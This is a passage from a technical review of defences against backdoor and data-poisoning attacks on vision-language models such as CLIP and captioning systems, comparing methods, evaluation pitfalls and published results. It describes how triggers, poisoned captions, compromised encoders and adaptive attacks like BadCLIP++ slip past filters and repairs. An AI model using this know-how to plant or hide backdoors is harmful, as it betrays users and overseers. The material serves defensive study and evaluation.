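| a brown dog banana digging in the dirt | 0.85 | 100 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| a small boat moored in the harbour | 0.40 | 40 | 1.00 | 0.70 |

The caption about a boat is entirely false, but it scores higher than the one with a stray "banana" because it is good English. The score is useful against attacks like VLOOD that insert phrases, since these insertions hardly change standard measures of word overlap. It is less useful against attacks that produce fluent but false descriptions.

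#### From the score to a defence

The method then has three stages:

1. Xu and colleagues build 3,000 poisoned examples of their own. They paste a 20 × 20 square of random noise onto each image, in one fixed place, and insert a target word into the correct caption.
2. A deep Q-network, a reinforcement learning program that estimates the future reward of each available action, learns where to put red squares. Each square is 20, 40, 60 or 80 pixels wide. On an image of 224 × 224 pixels, the smallest covers 0.8% and the largest 12.8%.
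3. The trained program masks images in the suspect dataset, and the backdoored model trains again on the result.

The program earns a reward of 3 if a mask raises $S$ by at least 0.1 and $F$ by at least 0.2. It earns 1 or 2 if only one of them rises enough, and loses 1 or 2 points if either falls significantly. Removing "banana" from the second caption in the table would earn the full reward. Correcting the boat caption would fix a worse error but earn less, because that caption is already perfectly fluent. The reward therefore favours correcting the kind of poisoning that Xu and colleagues built for training.

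The masks don't appear on users' images once the retrained model is in use. However, training on partly covered pictures makes the model perform worse on clean images. Xu and colleagues report an average fall of less than 15% in CIDEr, a score for how closely a generated caption agrees with captions that people wrote. That is a noticeable loss for a captioning system, though it may be acceptable if the alternative is to discard the model.

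#### Results

On COCO, the defence cut Shadowcast's success rate from 96.4% to 5.6%, and that of TrojVLM, which uses a small visual trigger, to 3.6%. It did much worse against two older attacks. After retraining, a visible patch still worked 45.7% of the time, and a faint pattern over the whole image worked 57.4% of the time. The result for the patch is surprising because the program learned its masks from a noise patch.

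Placing the red squares at random cut Shadowcast's success rate to 10.8%, so the learned policy and its fidelity score account for only about five points of the 91-point drop. Shadowcast relies on small, precise changes to an image, and a mask probably disrupts many of them wherever it is placed. A defender mainly worried about Shadowcast could try random masks first, because they need neither reinforcement learning nor a fidelity score.

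Another practical problem is that the fidelity score requires a clean model that can already caption the images. Someone with such a model could often deploy it instead of repairing the suspect one. The repair makes more sense if the clean model is smaller, or if the suspect model has skills that would take a lot of training to teach again. Xu and colleagues are also unclear about which images the defender should mask. They assume the defender can't tell poisoned examples from clean ones, but in one place they describe applying the masks to the poisoned samples. In practice, the defender would have to mask the whole dataset.

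### Looking for the trigger's effect instead

Other defences look for abnormal attention rather than checking whether a response is true. A trigger tends to draw the model's attention to a region of the image with no meaningful content. *Backdoor Cleaning without External Guidance in MLLM Fine-tuning* (NeurIPS 2025) filters the fine-tuning data by the entropy of the model's attention over the image, which is low when attention concentrates on a few places. *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* also traces the backdoor to abnormal attention between image and text, but acts while the model is in use, which avoids retraining.

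*Robust Anti-Backdoor Instruction Tuning in LVLMs* (2025) changes the training process by varying parts of the inputs, so that a trigger looks different from one example to the next, and by suppressing weights that respond unusually sharply. The reported success rates of seven attacks on Flickr30k and COCO fell to nearly zero, with less than 15% training overhead.

A user of a finished model can check for a backdoor by varying the question. In *Probing Semantic Insensitivity for Inference-Time Backdoor Defense in Multimodal Large Language Model*, Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026) alter the meaning of the prompt and measure how far the response and the model's confidence change. A clean model should give different answers when asked what animal is in the picture and what colour the ground is, so a model that returns the same advertising phrase both times is suspicious. The check needs no access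 to the model's weights and no clean data. It should work well for fixed refusals and inserted phrases, but perhaps less well for concept substitution, where a model that has mistaken a dog for a wolf could answer every question about the wolf sensibly.

### Plausible lies and compromised references

Like Semantic Shield, BYORn and SRD check whether a text fits an image. But they rely on a pretrained model to judge the fit, using its probabilities in BYORn and a reference caption in SRD. Neither method has a list of attributes, such as "hull" and "mast", that someone could read and correct. None of the defences for generative models described here uses explicit attributes, scene graphs or a knowledge graph.

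Pretrained probabilities work well when the attacker's text is absurd, but much less well when it is merely wrong. Suppose a driver asks whether a distant traffic light is green, the correct answer is "no", and the pretrained model gives "yes" a probability of 0.3. The penalty for the false answer is 1.20, well below the 1.97 for the boat caption, and a correct answer to a difficult question could easily have a higher penalty.

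Errors can also be harder to detect in long responses. If an unaltered response of 100 tokens has an average penalty of 0.70 and an attacker replaces one word with one that has a probability of 0.001, the average rises only to about 0.76. A defender could check the token with the highest penalty instead, but that would also flag rare names and technical terms. Separate questions about the objects, attributes and relations in the response would test these details better, so question-based screening of captions seems the most natural way to bring explicit knowledge into fine-tuning.

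Label-consistent attacks also exist for generative models. *CBV* (2026) presents one that uses diffusion models, a type of image generator, to make poisoned images that look natural and keep their correct text. The attacker publishes these images in a dataset and doesn't need to know anything about the victim's model. BYORn would be unlikely to replace the responses, because they are correct. Defences that check for unusual attention or activations are more likely to work, provided the trigger causes such patterns.

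The defence fails differently if the reference model is compromised. Liu and Zhang note that LLaVA uses one of OpenAI's CLIP encoders unchanged, and MiniGPT uses the EVA encoder unchanged. If an attacker has used BadVision to make such an encoder represent dog photographs containing a trigger as a picture of a boat, a reference model built on it would classify the boat caption as plausible. If prompted for a replacement, the model would probably generate another description of a boat, and the defence would add the attacker's text to the training data.

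Using a second generative model as the reference helps only if its image encoder comes from a different source. The defender can also test the encoder with a detector such as DECREE before fine-tuning.

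## Judging whether a defence holds

Nearly every defence works well in the paper that introduced it, and several do much worse in later papers. A defender using the published figures has to work out how much of the difference comes from the defence and how much from the test.

### Running or reading an evaluation

These steps can serve as a plan for a new test or as a checklist for a published one.

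1. State what the attacker controls and at what stage each defence acts. A filter, a training method and a repair need different access, so a ranking that mixes them is hard to interpret.
2. Give all the defences the same starting point. Repairs should receive the same backdoored checkpoint and the same clean data. Filters and training methods should receive the same poisoned dataset, initial weights and number of training steps.
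3. Use several kinds of trigger: a visible patch, a change to the whole image, an optimised trigger, and a trigger on images with true captions. Use more than one target class.
4. Test a poisoning rate that an attacker could plausibly reach on the web, such as 0.01% or less, as well as a high one.
5. Report clean accuracy beside attack success, on several datasets. Include the undefended model and a model that went through the same training on clean data.
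6. Use thousands of test images, and repeat the training with different random seeds.
7. Let an attacker who knows the defence design an attack against it, and report how well that attack works on an undefended model.

The choice of clean data alone can greatly change how well a defence appears to work. In *BadCLIP++*, a BadCLIP model repaired with CleanCLIP on COCO ranked the attacker's target first for 59% of triggered queries. When the repair and the test both used SBU, another collection of captioned photographs, the figure was 99%. The target class matters too. When Chen and colleagues changed BadCLIP's target from "banana" to "volcano", CASCADE's AUROC rose from 0.936 to 0.993.

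A defence can preserve accuracy on one dataset and lose it on others. CASCADE's average ImageNet accuracy was only 1.5 points below that of a model trained on clean data, but its average over six other datasets was 66.1%, compared with 72.0% for ordinary CLIP. On CIFAR-10, it scored 64.8% to CLIP's 75.6%. Some of this loss may come from fine-tuning on web captions rather than from the filter. A model fine-tuned on the same data without any poison would show whether it does, but the comparison on these six datasets doesn't include one.

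The undefended success rate matters because some attacks rarely succeed even without a defence. Two of the twelve earlier attacks in *BadCLIP++* succeeded less than 3% of the time without one, so a low rate for them after a defence is almost no evidence that the defence works.

Papers most often leave out the last step, testing the defence against adaptive attacks. *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (Kuniyilh and Machacy, 2026) concludes that existing defences are largely heuristic and often fail against adaptive attackers. It is a short review with no experiments of its own, but the few adaptive tests that exist give some support for caution. The average attack success rate against CASCADE was 0.12% for standard attacks and between 8% and 11% for attacks that its designers tailored to it.

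### What a small test can prove

Suppose an attack fails on every one of $n$ test images. If its true success rate is $p$ and the images are independent, the probability of this result is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this probability 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

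For 100 images, $p$ is 2.95%, so an attack that never succeeds in 100 trials could still have a true success rate of about 3%. The table gives this limit for test sizes used in this field.

| Test images, no successes | True rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 16, as in RoCLIP's test of targeted poisoning | 17% |
| 100, as in Semantic Shield's tests | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 49,950, the ImageNet validation set without the target class | 0.006% |

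An attack success rate of 3% can be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly. If each attempt is independent, someone who submits 50 triggered images has a 78% chance of at least one success.

Small tests are even worse at ranking two good defences. Suppose both are tested on the same 100 images, and the attack gets past one on five images and past the other on none. If the defences were equally good, each of those five images would be equally likely to count against either, so the probability that all five count against the same defence would be 2/32, or 6.25%. That is slightly too high to reject chance at the usual 5% level. Six images would be enough, because the probability falls to 3.1%.

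In the dog-to-boat test on COCO, Semantic Shield had a Hit@1 of 0.04% and the re-implemented RoCLIP 2.12%. On 100 images, this is a difference of about two, which can't separate them. (A share of 100 images also can't be 0.04%, so the printed figures probably average several runs or captions. Averaging over runs doesn't help much if the images stay the same.)

Testing on many images doesn't make up for training only a few models. Fifty thousand photographs are enough to measure one model's attack success rate very precisely, but a second model trained on the same data might learn the trigger better. If a defence works in five training runs out of five, the same formula gives an upper limit of 45% on its failure rate across runs. Lowering that limit to 5% takes 59 runs without a failure, and few groups could afford to train a large model that many times.

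Clean accuracy also varies between runs. Chen and colleagues report results for CASCADE with the same captioning network in two places, and the clean accuracies for the same four attacks differ by 0.3 to 0.8 points. A difference of less than a point between two defences is probably not worth much attention.

### Which published figures are comparable

The next table sets out the main test conditions for several defences and for the BadCLIP++ attack. "Conceptual" stands for Conceptual Captions.

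| Method | Training data | Image encoder | Pairs poisoned | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic Shield | COCO, Flickr30k | ViT-B/16, pretrained on ImageNet | 0.01% for backdoors, up to 0.24% for dog-to-boat | Hit@k on 100 images |
| SafeCLIP | 1 million Conceptual pairs and smaller sets | Trained from scratch | 0.05% to 0.15% | Attack success |
| OTCCLIP | COCO, Visual Genome, 1 million Conceptual pairs | ResNet-50 from scratch | 0.05% to 5%; the paper is inconsistent | Attack success |
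| DAO | 2.3 million Conceptual pairs | ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 from scratch | Mostly 0.01% to 0.1% | AUROC for pairs |
| CASCADE | 3 million Conceptual pairs | CLIP with ResNet-50 | 0.5% | False positives at full detection; attack success |
| CleanCLIP | 3 million Conceptual pairs | Trained from scratch | 0.05% | Attack success on ImageNet |
| CleanerCLIP | 500,000 Conceptual pairs | OpenAI's CLIP, ResNet-50 | 0.3% | Attack success on ImageNet |
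| GARD | 500,000 Conceptual pairs; a small photograph set for two attacks | OpenAI's CLIP, ViT-B/32 and ResNet-50 | 0.3% for the web-caption attacks | Attack success on ImageNet |
| BDetCLIP | 500,000 Conceptual pairs | CLIP, mostly ResNet-50 | 0.3% | AUROC for incoming images |
| BadCLIP++ | 500,000 Conceptual pairs | OpenAI's CLIP, mainly ResNet-50 | 0.3% | Attack success on ImageNet |

Semantic Shield's Hit@1 can't sensibly be compared with GARD's attack success rate. For Hit@1, the model searches a collection of captions, many of which may mention the target, while for GARD's attack success rate it chooses among 1,000 class names. An AUROC for training pairs also measures something different from an AUROC for incoming images. Poisoning rates differ too. The share of poisoned pairs is 50 times as large in a test at 0.5% as in one at 0.01%, which helps some filters and hurts others.

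CleanerCLIP, GARD and BadCLIP++ look much more alike, since all three papers fine-tuned OpenAI's ResNet-50 on 500,000 pairs with 1,500 poisoned. Their results for the same defences still disagree. These are attack success rates after repair, in per cent:

| Defence and attack | CleanerCLIP paper | GARD paper | BadCLIP++ paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| CleanCLIP, visible patch | 1.88 | 21.95 | 17.13 |
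| CleanCLIP, BadCLIP | 69.87 | 19.97 | 89.60 |
| CleanerCLIP, visible patch | 0.45 | not tested | 38.77 |
| CleanerCLIP, BadCLIP | 17.85 | not tested | 1.61 |

Even the ranking of attacks differs between papers. In the CleanerCLIP paper, BadCLIP survives CleanerCLIP much better than a plain patch does, while in the BadCLIP++ paper the plain patch survives better. The GARD paper uses "mushroom" as BadCLIP's target instead of the usual "banana", and takes its false captions from real web captions about mushrooms. Learning rates, patch colour and the choice of clean pairs could also contribute. A typical results table would not include these details, so figures from different papers are safest treated as rough indications, even when the main settings match.

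### Nine attacks in one comparison

Chen and colleagues avoid some of these problems by testing CASCADE alongside rival defences. They used a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 and poisoned 0.5% of the pairs in Conceptual Captions. The table gives percentages averaged over nine attacks on ImageNet, except that the last column leaves out BadCLIP.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Attack success, all nine | BadCLIP alone | Other eight |
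|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.90 | 80.37 | 98.85 | 78.1 |
| CleanCLIP | 54.32 | 19.74 | 89.60 | 11.0 |
| RoCLIP | 45.11 | 7.26 | 47.20 | 2.3 |
| CleanerCLIP | 52.72 | 6.48 | 17.85 | 5.1 |
| DAO | 56.07 | 3.71 | 11.62 | 2.7 |
| InverTune | 55.92 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.5 |
| CASCADE | 58.17 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.1 |

Compared with the 59.69% accuracy of a model trained on clean data, CASCADE loses the least accuracy and RoCLIP by far the most. BadCLIP alone accounts for half of CleanCLIP's average attack success. CleanerCLIP also has a better average than RoCLIP only because of BadCLIP, since RoCLIP does better on average across the other eight attacks. The averages therefore depend heavily on which attacks the researchers include, and the BadCLIP column is the most relevant one for a defender who expects optimised triggers.

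CleanerCLIP is the only defence in the table that uses attributes and relations. It improves greatly on CleanCLIP, but DAO and InverTune have lower averages without using either.

There are three reasons to be careful with this ranking. The first is that CASCADE was compared with the five other methods in-house, so there was more incentive to tune CASCADE well than to tune the others.

The table also compares defences that do different jobs. CASCADE and DAO remove suspicious pairs before training. The accuracy of nearly 60% implies that training started from OpenAI's clean model, since models trained from scratch on the same collection reach only about 19%. If a filter removes almost every poisoned pair, the poisoning barely affects that clean model. CleanCLIP, CleanerCLIP and InverTune have the harder task of repairing a model that has already learned the backdoor. The table gives someone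 with access to the training data a reason to filter it, but the CASCADE and DAO rows are irrelevant to someone who has only a downloaded model.

The most serious doubt is whether all the results are new. Chen and colleagues say they re-implemented the rival defences with the official code under the same settings. However, their attack success rates for CleanerCLIP match those of Xun and colleagues to two decimal places for all six attacks the two papers share. For CleanCLIP, the accuracy and attack success rate match the figures in *BadCLIP++* for a visible patch, a faint pattern and BadCLIP. The earlier papers used a poisoning rate of 0.3%, whereas Chen and colleagues used 0.5%. Training involves enough randomness that separate runs would hardly ever agree so closely, so the table probably combines new results with figures from earlier work.

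The test of CASCADE on other encoders also has an odd pattern. For five attacks in a row, accuracy with ViT-B/16 is exactly 4.00 points higher than with ViT-B/32. This could be a mistake in preparing the table, which could be checked against the training logs. The pattern doesn't mean that CASCADE fails, but small differences at the bottom of the ranking, such as 0.12% against 0.46%, are weak evidence until someone else repeats the comparison.

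Wang and colleagues come closer to a controlled test of repairs. They gave each method the same backdoored checkpoint and repeated the ViT-B/32 comparison with matched clean data, though they too were testing their own method.

### How defences fared against BadCLIP++

BadCLIP++, an attack designed to avoid detection and survive fine-tuning, appeared in February 2026, after most of these defences. The paper tests it against nineteen defences. Eight of these produce a trained model whose attack success rate can be measured, and the table gives their results in per cent. TSC and UBT have not been covered so far. TSC repairs a model by exploiting symmetries in its weights, and UBT tries to make a model forget suspicious associations.

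| Defence | Visible patch | BadCLIP | BadCLIP++ | Clean accuracy, BadCLIP++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean fine-tuning | 64.52 | 92.50 | 99.99 | 54.12 |
| CleanCLIP | 17.13 | 89.60 | 99.98 | 54.45 |
| CleanerCLIP | 38.77 | 1.61 | 96.32 | 53.22 |
| TSC | 93.89 | 96.57 | 99.99 | 55.51 |
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | 96.56 | 99.68 | 99.91 | 45.62 |
| UBT | 0.00 | 0.02 | 98.67 | 57.20 |
| RoCLIP | 91.06 | 90.13 | 97.05 | 57.03 |
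| SafeCLIP | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.37 | 15.21 |

UBT is the clearest example of how a defence can look almost perfect when tested only on older attacks. None of the twelve earlier attacks in the paper succeeded more than 4.33% of the time against UBT, but BadCLIP++ succeeded 98.67% of the time. CleanerCLIP shows nearly the same pattern for optimised triggers, with BadCLIP succeeding 1.61% of the time and BadCLIP++ 96.32%.

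The tables in *BadCLIP++* don't support its abstract's claim of an attack success rate above 99.90% under nineteen defences. Eleven are detectors, which flag pairs, images or models and don't by themselves yield an attack success rate. Of the other eight, only four leave the rate above 99.90%, and SafeCLIP reduces it to 0.37%.

The paper dismisses SafeCLIP for its low clean accuracy, which may be unfair. SafeCLIP reached only 20.94% even on unpoisoned data, but other researchers get similar accuracy when they train from scratch on a few million pairs. The other defences get most of their accuracy from OpenAI's CLIP. If SafeCLIP started from scratch here, as it normally does, most of the gap comes from the missing pretraining rather than the defence. Its 0.37% attack success rate would also be weaker evidence that it works, because the trigger was optimised on OpenAI's model and might do poorly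 on any model trained from scratch. Training an undefended model from scratch on the same pairs would show how much of each result is due to SafeCLIP.

The filters did badly as well. VDC, the question-based filter, flagged 29% of the clean pairs and missed about 630 of the 1,500 poisoned ones. DAO missed about 470. Each filter missed more poisoned pairs than the 300 Carlini and Terzis used to create a backdoor that worked half the time.

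PSBD, a filter that looks for unusual shifts in a model's predictions, flagged about half of the clean pairs but only 0.30% of the poisoned ones. Removing the flagged pairs would nearly double the share of poisoned pairs in the dataset, whereas random deletion would leave that share about the same. Against BadCLIP, PSBD had caught 92.8% of the poisoned pairs.

These results come from the attack's designers, and no independent replication seems to exist. The threat also depends on how the trigger reaches the model. In tests with printed triggers on real objects, BadCLIP++ succeeded 65% of the time, a plain patch 18% and BadCLIP never. Success rates near 100% apply to an attacker who can submit an edited image file, and they overstate the danger to a system that takes images only from its own camera.

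### Testing whether the knowledge matters

No published comparison by another team appears to include Semantic Shield. It is missing from the nine-attack comparison, the GARD comparison and the nineteen defences in *BadCLIP++*. This may be partly because it needs a vision transformer, while most of these tests use a ResNet-50. So nobody knows how the main defence built on knowledge elements would do against BadCLIP, let alone BadCLIP++.

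Adding Semantic Shield to such a comparison would show whether it works, but not why. It adds a penalty and a weight to ordinary training, and either might weaken a backdoor simply by making training harder. Knowledge-based defences need a control like the one Wang and colleagues ran for GARD, which could have been just a form of adversarial training, the standard way to make a model resist small changes to its input. They ran ordinary adversarial training with the same 20,000 images and the same schedule. On the ResNet-50, BadCLIP still succeeded 76.58% of the time after this training, compared with 0.03% after GARD.

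A suitable experiment would train the same vision transformer from scratch on 3 million web pairs, so that no clean pretraining helps the defence. It would compare four versions of Semantic Shield:

- Real elements: each pair gets the list that a language model wrote for its caption.
- Shuffled elements: each pair gets the list of another pair, chosen at random. The phrases, the loss and the amount of computation stay the same, but the list no longer describes the caption.
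- Whole caption: the caption itself serves as the only element. This keeps a check for mismatches but removes the fine detail.
- Absent: the model trains with the ordinary contrastive loss.

In the shuffled version, a random list will match most images poorly, so nearly every pair would get a low weight and the model would learn less about everything, including the trigger. To prevent this, the researchers could rank the scores in each batch and assign weights by rank, using the same fixed set of weights in the first three versions, with an average of 1 to match the fourth. They should also compare attack success at equal clean accuracy.

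The attacker in this experiment controls only the data but knows how the defence creates and uses its elements. The attacker should adapt the captions and the trigger to each version, with the same computing budget for each. An attack tailored only to the real elements would make the other versions look better than they are. Two poisoning rates, 0.01% and 0.3%, would cover a plausible attack and a heavy one. A plain patch trigger would serve as a reference.

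The pattern of attack success rates under the adaptive attack would then distinguish the explanations:

| Real | Shuffled | Whole caption | Absent | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | High | High | The fine-grained details protect the model |
| Low | High | Low | High | Any reasonable check for mismatches is enough |
| Low | Low | Low | High | The extra loss works as general regularisation |
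| High | High | High | High | The defence doesn't hold against this attacker |

If the absent version also had a low rate, the attack would be too weak to test anything.

Four versions, two attacks, two rates and five random seeds make 80 training runs. DAO's training run on a similar dataset took about 100 GPU-hours, so 80 runs would take about 8,000, plus the work of designing the attacks. A first round with only the adaptive attack at 0.01% would take 20 runs. If the real and shuffled versions share their seeds, chance alone would give the real elements a lower attack success rate in all five pairs of runs about 3% of the time.
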